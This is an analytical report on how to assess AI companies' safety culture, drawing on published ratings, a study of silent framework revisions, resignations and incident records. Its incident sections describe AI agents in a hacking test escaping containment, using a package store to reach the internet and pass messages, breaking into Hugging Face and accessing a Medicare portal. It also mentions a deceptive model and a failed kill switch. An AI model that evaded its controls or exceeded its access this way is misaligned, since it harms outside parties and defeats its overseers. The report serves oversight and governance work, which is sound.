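His claim that companies weren't hiring people who cared about safety culture looks weaker now, because most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. But people who care about AI risk don't necessarily know how to run a safe organisation, and those early employees are now a small part of the company. He was also too generous to airlines and nuclear operators when he said that they stop everything if there is a safety problem. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that Boeing made unsafe design choices in an industry known for its safety culture.

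A harder objection is that his argument is circular. He wants audits to help make people care, but audits work best once people already care. He partly answers this by noting that an audit can make a lack of safety widely known. Customers, regulators or employees could then press for change even if the managers didn't care.

### Culture is not an operating system

Kroll and colleagues, writing in July 2026, agree that culture matters but warn against assuming that a company can simply put one in place. They take this point from the sociologist Silbey, who objected to using culture to explain accidents. A company's culture may allow a junior engineer to stop a launch, but the outcome depends on whether her managers have already agreed to accept the loss. Appointing an official critic also achieves little if everyone knows that the criticism is a formality.

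Their best example of what does work comes from the software industry. In site reliability engineering, a discipline that Google developed to keep its services running, managers agree in advance on how much failure they will tolerate. If a service must be available 99.9% of the time, it has an "error budget" of about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once failures have used up the budget, engineers can hold back new features until the service is stable. Senior managers can usually overrule them, but doing so requires a formal review.

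An AI developer could make similar commitments, such as stopping a type of experiment after a set number of containment failures. As Kroll and colleagues recognise, the analogy is limited because site reliability engineering accepts "the right amount" of failure, while no amount of catastrophe is acceptable. Downtime is also easy to count, whereas a dangerous flaw may stay hidden until it does harm.

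The advice from Kroll and colleagues is useful even to readers who object that they dismiss the risks from future AI that worry many developers' own employees, because a company that ignores bad news will handle those risks badly too. An assessor following the advice would also look for commitments that managers made before they knew what keeping them would require.

### Would nuclear-style practice fit software?

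Sceptics think the comparison with nuclear power is mistaken. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argues that AI models are complicated but ordinary software and engineers can control them with existing tools. According to Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Fight Splits the Industry in Two Camps*, he also thinks companies have no reason to release unsafe products because doing so would lose them customers.

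The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* on Overcoming Bias, sees no clear line between AI and other software. He estimates that the cost of getting a model to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year. At that rate, something that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in three years, so rules meant for a few companies could spread to thousands. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the criteria for judging a model safe enough to help build its successor.

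The sceptics' strongest argument is that a software company can often fix a mistake within hours, so procedures that make sense for a nuclear reactor, which can't easily be rebuilt, could delay useful software for little gain in safety. They could also delay the medical or scientific work that depends on that software.

Huang's argument works well for ordinary software whose faults are easy to reverse. It is weaker for a model that can break into another company's systems during a test, because a later fix doesn't undo the intrusion. Market pressure does little to prevent this, since the victim may not be a customer. Nvidia profits from rapid AI development, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

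Hanson's and Lorica's objections apply mainly to regulation. A company can assess its own culture without a legal definition of AI, and a survey wouldn't slow it down much. If 5,000 employees each spent 20 minutes on the full British nuclear questionnaire, it would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one person's working year. A safety culture also requires a company to accept delays, such as postponing a launch to investigate an ambiguous test result. Such a delay could cost far more than the survey, and a company can complete the survey without ever accepting one.

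## What do published ratings of AI companies measure?

Published ratings of AI companies mostly measure what the companies have written about safety. Two ratings score something like safety culture, but neither involved asking employees how their company works in practice. An assessor needs to know what each score is based on before treating it as evidence about culture.

### SaferAI's culture scores

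In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They read only the frameworks, so a company got no credit for good practices it described elsewhere. On each criterion, a framework scored 10% for a bare mention, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment and 90% for a comprehensive one.

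Three of the criteria concern culture. "Tone from the top" measures whether leaders commit to managing risk, "risk culture" measures whether the company builds awareness of risk into its work, and "speak-up culture" measures whether staff can report concerns safely. The table gives some of the scores and the reasons for them.

| Criterion | Company | Score | What earned the points |
|---|---|---|---|
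| Tone from the top | Anthropic | 50% | A commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards |
| | xAI | 50% | A statement that it "seriously considers safety and security", with warnings about misuse and loss of control |
| | Google DeepMind | 10% | A remark that the framework complements Google's other safety practices |
| Risk culture | NVIDIA | 75% | Risk awareness in daily work, interviews with engineers about early warning signs, regular safety drills |
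| | Anthropic | 50% | Compulsory training in information security |
| | xAI | 50% | A possible survey of employees about future developments in AI |
| Speak-up culture | Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and a promise not to use contracts to stop staff raising safety concerns publicly |
| | G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates | 90% | Anonymous reporting and a promise to deal with reports promptly |
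| | xAI | 75% | Whistleblower protections, including for reports to government agencies |
| | OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no commitment in the framework against retaliation |

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. Stelling and colleagues report that the same number of companies scored 10% or less on speak-up culture, but they also list five that scored above 10%, so the number can be at most seven.

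The credit for xAI's survey is hard to justify. xAI wrote that it might ask employees for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI". The answers could help xAI spot a new risk, but they would be forecasts about technology. An employee could correctly predict that models will soon be able to design viruses and still be afraid to tell her manager that a safety test went wrong. xAI also didn't commit to running the survey. Stelling and colleagues' rules give less credit for "may" than for "will", yet the survey earned as much as Anthropic's compulsory training.

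NVIDIA's drills would be better evidence, because an assessor could ask when the last one took place and what the company changed afterwards. But NVIDIA received its 75% for promising drills, whether or not it has held any.

Culture also has little influence on the overall scores. Governance counts for a quarter of the total, and culture is one of six parts of governance. If those parts counted equally, culture would make up about 4% of a company's score. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

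Some of the other governance scores are more informative about how a company would handle bad news. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose role is to challenge management. OpenAI scored 50% on that criterion for its Safety Advisory Group, although its leaders can make decisions without the group. All 12 scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, which a company that welcomed criticism could easily promise.

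Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework says. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores are becoming outdated, since Anthropic has replaced the version of its framework that they assessed, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

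### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more kinds of evidence. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how to weigh the evidence.

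The area closest to culture is governance and accountability, which has four indicators:

- Whether the company's legal structure lets it put safety before profit.
- How much of its whistleblowing policy is public.
- How good that policy is.
- Its reporting culture and its record of treating whistleblowers.

The institute also sent each company a survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing, including who oversees reports, whether investigators need management's approval, who is protected and how quickly the company must reply. Company representatives answered, so the results describe each policy as the company presents it.

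| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.5 | No |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | No |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 | Yes, except on whistleblowing |

The policy scores combine 29 items, most based on international standards for whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Google's score of 5.6 comes from its survey answers, which outsiders can't compare with the policy.

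OpenAI's ratings show how much the choice of documents matters. Stelling and colleagues looked for a promise of non-retaliation in its safety framework and gave it 25% for speak-up culture. The Future of Life Institute read OpenAI's separate policy on raising concerns and gave the company full marks for prohibiting retaliation. An OpenAI employee would probably consult that policy, so the institute's approach is fairer here.

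The four leading companies did well on the early stages of reporting a concern, such as offering several channels. They also scored between 7 and 10 for the range of people they protect, which should include contractors and suppliers. That could help a worker at a labelling firm, but only if she knows the policy exists.

The companies did much worse on checking whether their systems for reporting concerns work. All nine scored zero for tracking results such as the number of reports, how long investigations took and how satisfied the people who made the reports were. All nine also scored zero for watching for retaliation during the year after an investigation. The Future of Life Institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so some companies may do these things privately. Even so, an outsider can't calculate how long any of these companies takes to reply to a concern.

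The indicator for reporting culture is the only one of the four that directly covers how companies have treated people who spoke out. Meta's written policy is reasonable, but the graders marked the company down partly for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Current employees may learn more about the risk of speaking out from that case than from the policy.

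But this record is patchy, and some of it has little to do with AI safety. One entry for Google concerns a sales employee who said she lost her job for reporting a manager's lewd behaviour in front of clients. Google denied retaliating, and a tribunal dismissed her claims. The institute found no reported cases for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Like a low number of internal reports, this could be a good or a bad sign, and the graders disagreed about how to treat it.

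### Why the ratings disagree about xAI

Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute both rated xAI poorly on governance. The Institute gave it an F. Stelling and colleagues gave it 16% for governance as a whole, below the median of 20%, and zero for reporting risks to senior managers and the board. xAI had written more about culture than about who would act on a warning, and it averaged 58% on the study's three culture criteria, close to Anthropic's 63%.

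The difference is partly due to timing. Stelling and colleagues scored a framework from August 2025, while the institute's experts saw evidence up to June 2026. But newer information can't explain xAI's low whistleblowing score. xAI did not answer the institute's latest survey, so that score is based on answers from the previous edition, in winter 2025.

A better explanation is that the ratings required different levels of detail. xAI got 75% on one broad criterion for writing that its staff have whistleblower protections that let them warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The institute divided the subject into 29 narrower items. xAI did well on offering several reporting channels and protecting people who report in good faith, but it got zero on most of the others, including anonymous two-way communication and a list of forbidden forms of retaliation.

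xAI's treatment of whistleblowers probably had little to do with the F. The only case the institute lists is a leak in 2025 about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to help train xAI's chatbot. This suggests that some staff were uneasy, but it isn't evidence of retaliation. The evidence on xAI's legal structure is more damaging. In May 2024 xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, a company with a stated duty to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, it was still claiming that status in court a year later.

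The F therefore largely reflects how little xAI has disclosed. A secretive company could get the same grade whether its culture was good or bad. Secrecy is still relevant, since the IAEA counts openness towards regulators and the public as part of safety culture. But neither rating can show whether an xAI engineer who found a serious fault would report it, or how her manager would respond.

### Do staff know and trust the channels?

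The most direct way to find out whether employees trust a reporting channel is to ask them. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for at least 70% of staff to agree in an anonymous survey that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". However, its evidence on reporting culture at the nine companies includes no such survey results. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI workers who want to flag risks, helped the institute analyse companies' policies, but even the best policy doesn't help employees who don't know it exists.

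The 70% target also covers only fear, and employees keep quiet for other reasons too. Suppose 60% of a company's employees know how to report a concern, 70% of those feel safe doing so, and half of that group expect somebody to act. Only 21% of employees then meet all three conditions. The British nuclear survey already measures the last two separately, and a survey of AI staff should add the first.

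The target's meaning also depends on how many staff respond. If 40% do, roughly the rate in the British banking surveys, 70% agreement means only 28% of all staff have said they feel safe.

An outside group could survey AI workers without their employers' permission, which would make it harder for managers to influence the answers. But the group would have trouble finding a representative sample. If a whistleblower charity appealed for responses, for example, it would probably attract people who are already worried. The group would also have to confirm that respondents work at the company without collecting details that could identify them. The results could still expose a serious problem, such as a team whose members have never seen the reporting policy, but they would be a poor basis for ranking companies.

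### Changes that companies did not announce

A rating of a document becomes outdated when the company changes the document. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how often AI companies tell readers what they have changed in their safety frameworks. The study covers the same 12 companies as SaferAI's and traces 710 commitments across 12 revisions. For each significant change, Zhu checked whether the company's own account of the revision was enough to show which commitment had changed and in what direction.

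For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for a model that speeds up AI research used to mention doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The new version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels but did not mention removing the number from this one.

Companies published accounts of eight revisions, but readers could not fully identify 64% of the significant changes from those accounts. This figure includes changes that companies mentioned only vaguely, for example by saying that some procedural commitments had changed. The accounts contained no hint of 30% of the changes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

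Zhu also found that 75% of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show how much the frameworks shrank overall. Counting the new commitments as changes lowers the share to just under half.

The most relevant finding for culture is that companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Readers could not fully identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions, though the difference was sometimes tiny. Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations:

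- Specialists may each know about their own changes while nobody sees the whole. This would leave gaps in the account, but it gives no reason for bad news to go missing more often than good news.
- Organisations may display a better version of themselves to outsiders than the one they live by. This fits the pattern better. It doesn't require anyone to deceive on purpose, since the people who write the announcements may simply be proud of the new measures.

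A company can explain a revision without listing everything that changed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, and Stelling and colleagues praised it for publishing its reasons. But Zhu found that readers could not fully identify 58 of the 86 significant changes in that revision. One of them removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only company that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit. It has done so for five revisions, but not for this one, which was its largest.

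An important weakness of the study is that no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Versions of Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding and the later checks, and Zhu settled the disagreements. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less well on whether a company had announced the change fully or only in part. The 30% figure doesn't depend on that distinction, so it is more reliable than the 64% figure.

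Unannounced changes are a useful indicator of culture because each revision is a decision the company made. But they only show what outsiders could learn, and the company might have given its own staff a full list of the changes and debated each one. An assessor with internal access could pick the ten most important weakened commitments and ask who proposed each change, who objected, and whether a model was close to the old threshold at the time.

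### Which attributes the ratings reach

The Future of Life Institute warns that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture. The table compares the evidence from the ratings and Zhu's study with the attributes that safety culture assessors in other industries look for.

| Attribute | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Statements in frameworks, legal structure, weakened commitments | Budgets, promotions and launches that leaders delayed |
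| Communication | How fully companies announce changes to their frameworks | Whether warnings reach the right people inside the company |
| Challenge | Formal advisory groups | Whether an objection ever changes a decision |
| Reporting | Whistleblowing policies and public disputes | Whether staff know and trust the channels, and what happens to reports |
| Accountability | Named risk officers and committees | How the company treats people of different ranks who break the rules |
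| Competence | Promises of training and drills | Whether staff can do the work |
| Ethics | Non-disparagement agreements and court cases | Compromises that nobody made public |

Published ratings cover reporting best, because whistleblowing policies are easy to compare and disputes sometimes become public. They cover competence worst, since a company could get full marks for training without showing that its evaluators can find a dangerous capability.

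The ratings also barely cover subcontractors. The institute asked companies whether their outside evaluators had financial or other ties to them, and its graders noted that payments from developers limit some evaluators' independence. But neither rating assesses whether an evaluator's staff can report a careless test, or whether data labellers have time to do their work properly. A developer could therefore improve its grade by extending its whistleblowing policy to contractors, even if its suppliers changed nothing.

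## What can incidents and staff testimony show?

Incidents and staff testimony can show how people in a company respond to bad news, which ratings of published documents mostly can't. The best-documented case is at OpenAI, where staff saw several signs in 2026 that AI agents were escaping their controls, but nobody stopped the escapes for good until the agents had broken into another company. Departing employees describe a culture that fits this record. There is much less evidence about other developers, partly because they have disclosed less, so ranking companies by their incidents and resignations would be a mistake.

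### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep them offline and apart from one another. But it had given them access to Artifactory, a store of software packages, and they found ways to use the store to reach the internet and leave each other messages.

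The table lists the main warnings that OpenAI describes in its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
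| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Staff stopped ExploitGym and linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

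By 20 July, somebody at OpenAI had known about the message board for about eight weeks. The responders on 27 June also knew about it, but the leaders in charge of the next incident, eight days later, did not. People who could investigate the warning had received it, but it was not passed from one group to the next.

On 27 June, the on-call staff let the work continue without establishing that it was safe, a habit that both nuclear lists of traits warn against. The decision may have seemed reasonable at the time, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, and an alert about agents scanning a network could look like a sign that the test was working.

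The restart on 7 July is more worrying. Staff had fixed the flaw they knew about, but they had not understood what the agents were doing with it, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI discovered its own agents' role nine days after the first break-in. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day, so most of the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened.

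### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. That suggests some of this was unclear in June.

The most important change is that when one of the most severe alerts arrives, responders must now pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a similar rule had applied on 27 June and the alert had counted as severe, staff would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

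OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the test after the alert on 27 June.

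The new safeguards may not yet be reliable. A "kill switch" later failed to stop a rogue OpenAI agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

### How far to trust the reports

Nearly everything known about who received these warnings comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are fairly credible because they damage its reputation, and Hugging Face's announcement independently confirms part of the timeline. But OpenAI worked with outside lawyers during its response and had reason to choose its words carefully. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

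OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, gave them more data and answered their questions. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

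The researchers' report is good evidence about the agents but weak evidence about the company's culture. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which began on 26 June, a month after the internal team's sighting. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope, and the researchers did not see its technical report before publication. They therefore can't confirm why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

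OpenAI could also remove non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. In a footnote, they add that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions and were honest to disclose the pressure, but it may have softened the report's tone. America's aviation accident investigators, by contrast, don't need Boeing's permission to investigate or publish.

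The Decoder reports that METR has since called for fuller investigations, which would take weeks or months and check whether a developer's planned fixes address the causes. Public authorities may also obtain records that OpenAI has not published. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents. Emails from late May could show whom the internal team told.

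### The Australian Medicare portal

A second OpenAI incident shows how an assessor can use just three dates to measure communication. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September.

The total delay was 84 days, but it combines two delays with different causes:

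- **Detection** took between 44 and 74 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. This mostly reflects how well the company monitored its agents.
- **Notification** took between 10 and 40 days. This depends more on culture, because somebody at the company already knew and had to decide whom to tell.

Ten days might be enough time to confirm what had happened and find the right official, but forty days would be much harder to defend. An assessor would therefore need to know the exact date in August and ask who knew, what they were still checking, and who approved the message to the government. The dates don't show how serious the access was.

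OpenAI's technical report of 26 August included a plan to clarify who makes decisions about notifying affected parties. The Australian government heard about the Medicare case 15 days later. OpenAI had told Hugging Face within a day of finding the link to the attack, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. The Medicare case may be a better test of openness if the government didn't already know about it.

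### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026 and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the company's safety framework, so he had seen more of its safety work than most employees.

Robinson mainly objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening its safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures get worse as models improve. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he traced the practice to "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

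Robinson's most useful claim for an assessor is about hiring. In extracts reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, he says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or preventing reactor meltdowns. OpenAI could check this against its personnel records, whereas a verdict such as "broken" is much harder to test.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also listed stronger security, more work with outside evaluators and better monitoring, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. These measures are relevant, but none addresses the point about hiring.

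Some current employees also responded publicly. Joshua Achiam called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", though he thought practices adequate a year earlier had become inadequate as models improved. His agreement deserves weight because he still worked at the company. Another employee, who posts as "roon", defended iterative deployment as a success and argued that if models are now too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this by releasing them.

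The Hugging Face attack only partly fits that argument, because OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that was mainly responsible. But it supports Robinson's broader complaint, since staff continued the work and dealt with problems as they appeared.

Robinson hired a public relations firm, although he said he alone decided to speak out. The firm's involvement is a reason to expect a polished account, but it doesn't make his claims false. According to Tom's Hardware, he also said he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible. An assessor could ask what he proposed internally and who replied.

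Robinson's complaint has a precedent. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the departure of Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, or making models behave as intended. Similar complaints from two senior people, two years apart, are better evidence than one. But Robinson knew that others had made such criticisms before him, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

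### The dismissed safety researchers

Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. The Israeli report *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* (ynet) says the company accused them of sharing such information with outside security parties.

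The podcast host Rob Wiblin gives a less favourable account. He reports that all three lost their jobs in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m., and that the reasons they say they were given were weak and differed from person to person. OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust without saying what it was. Wiblin suspects that the original reasons were pretexts, but he also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the dismissals came out of an investigation into leaks. He campaigns for outsiders to put more pressure on AI companies, so his interpretation needs checking.

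A company can legitimately dismiss people for leaking secrets, and it can also use a leak as an excuse to remove critics. To distinguish the two, an assessor would need to know what information the researchers shared, whether they had first raised a concern internally, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rule. Without those facts, the dismissals are not good evidence of retaliation. They could still discourage other staff from speaking up, especially if nobody explains what they are allowed to share.

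### Departures and disputes at Anthropic

The public criticism of Anthropic is harder to use as evidence about safety culture. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. His remark could describe serious compromises over safety or the ordinary frustrations of a growing company.

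Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that Anthropic was reckless to continue developing advanced AI. In November he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day it sold shares to the public. He objected mainly to what the company is building. A company could respond well to every internal warning and still build something Coxon considers too dangerous, just as an opponent of nuclear power might object to a well-run reactor.

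Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". But Adler used to work at OpenAI, and he was reporting other people's opinions about a risk, not describing how Anthropic's managers treat a failed test.

Wiblin complains that Anthropic promoted its draft AI bill privately, making it hard for insiders or outsiders to object. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. An assessor could ask how many employees saw the draft beforehand and whether any objection changed it.

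Outsiders have also praised Anthropic. The blog thezvi reports a greater sense of responsibility among its technical staff than at other developers, but says that some employees assume they will muddle through because they run things better than their rivals. These impressions come from conversations with people the blogger happened to meet, but overconfidence is still worth investigating at a company with a good reputation. The Baker Panel found complacency even at the BP refinery where trust was highest.

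### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is too little evidence to judge the other three companies. The Irregular incidents involved models from Meta and Google, and Entrepreneur mentions departures from xAI among resignations over safety, ethics and speed. None of this shows who inside these companies received a warning or how long they took to act, so an assessor can't compare them with OpenAI.

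### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees think its safety culture is poor, and five of them resign and write essays about it. At a second company of the same size, 600 think the culture is poor, but most are afraid to speak, and again only five resign and write essays. A newspaper reader would see the same number of critics at both companies.

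Critics' motives also vary. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). She feared that advertising would give the company a reason to break its promises to users. That is a serious ethical concern, but it is weak evidence of whether engineers report faults. Some critics also become competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they distrusted its leaders on safety, although Nolan reports that personal conflicts played a part.

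Employees who stay may sound positive because they fear dismissal, own shares or like their colleagues. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused would lose the shares they had already earned, which were often worth more than the rest of their pay. The silence of people who left while this rule applied is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied.

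Differences in disclosure similarly bias comparisons between companies. An open developer looks worse than a secretive one with the same number of incidents, just as honest injury reporting can make a depot look more dangerous. Much of the criticism of OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack relies on a timeline that OpenAI published. But disclosure doesn't always reflect openness. OpenAI announced its role only after Hugging Face had gone public and called in law enforcement, when staying silent would have been risky.

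An assessor can reduce these biases by giving more weight to specific claims that records can confirm and to statements against the speaker's interests. OpenAI's admission about its escalation process and Achiam's support for Robinson both meet the second test. A resignation letter that only expresses alarm meets neither test, but it may help identify a team worth interviewing.

### Pauses and cancelled releases

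After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company said this work had caused significant costs and delays, so the pause was more than symbolic. It had also moved staff to security and safety work.

The pause can also be seen as a late response, because OpenAI had reasons to stop the agents in May, June and early July, when stopping them would have been less disruptive and might have protected Hugging Face. But the pause was partly preventive, since OpenAI cites the growing abilities of Astra, its next major model, as a separate reason for stronger safeguards.

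The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September is better evidence of a healthy culture. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reportedly said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. The company acted on a test result before release. Its motives are uncertain, since it was under intense public scrutiny. It also released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, which may have made Astra easier to cancel.

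To interpret a pause, an assessor needs to know what managers knew beforehand and whether they had already agreed on a rule for stopping. Public evidence about pauses is also biased, because the best ones may never be reported publicly. If the on-call staff had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June and fixed the problem, outsiders might never have heard about it.

### Warnings that did not lead to action

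OpenAI's staff and tools detected trouble several times, but the warnings either did not reach the right people or did not lead them to stop the work for long. The company made large and costly changes after the harm became public. This sequence fits Robinson's description of a company that relies on fixing problems as they arise, although his essay can't count as separate confirmation of the attack because he cites the attack in it.

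It is less clear why the warnings stalled. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the team that saw the message board in May was afraid to report it. The company says that people did not yet understand what the board meant for containing agents. If so, they resembled the foremen at Olkiluoto, who knew they should report safety problems but couldn't always recognise them. A survey asking OpenAI's employees whether they felt safe to speak up could have produced high scores that month and missed this problem.

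State officials have requested documents that could change this assessment. If the documents show that senior managers received the May warning and chose to continue, the main failure would be in leadership, and better training in recognising warning signs would not fix it.

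## How could an AI developer's safety culture be assessed?

An outside assessor could judge an AI developer's safety culture by surveying staff anonymously, interviewing some of them, and checking how managers handled a sample of past decisions and concerns. None of the main European or American rules requires all three, but some make developers keep records that an assessor would want, and one mentions staff surveys.

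### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a good culture. It is a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 8.3 of that chapter, they promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". The online copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives seven examples of indicators:

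1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
2. People can communicate clearly about decisions on severe risks, and challenge them.
3. Staff who assess risks have the independence and incentives to judge them without bias.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
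5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

The fourth and fifth indicators are the most useful, because they concern what staff think and what happens to their reports. The seventh covers anyone who works for the company, which should include contractors. But all seven are only examples joined by "and/or", so a company could skip the survey and cite its annual reminder about whistleblowing instead. The measure also sets no minimum response rate or score.

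Other parts of the Code may help an assessor more. Developers must keep track of their key decisions about severe risks and explain to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, how they decided to go ahead with each model. At least once a year, they must check whether they followed their own framework and record the reasons for any departures. An official could compare these accounts with the minutes of the meetings they describe. The AI Office may have too few staff to do this often. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

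In August 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the culture measure. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

### California and Illinois

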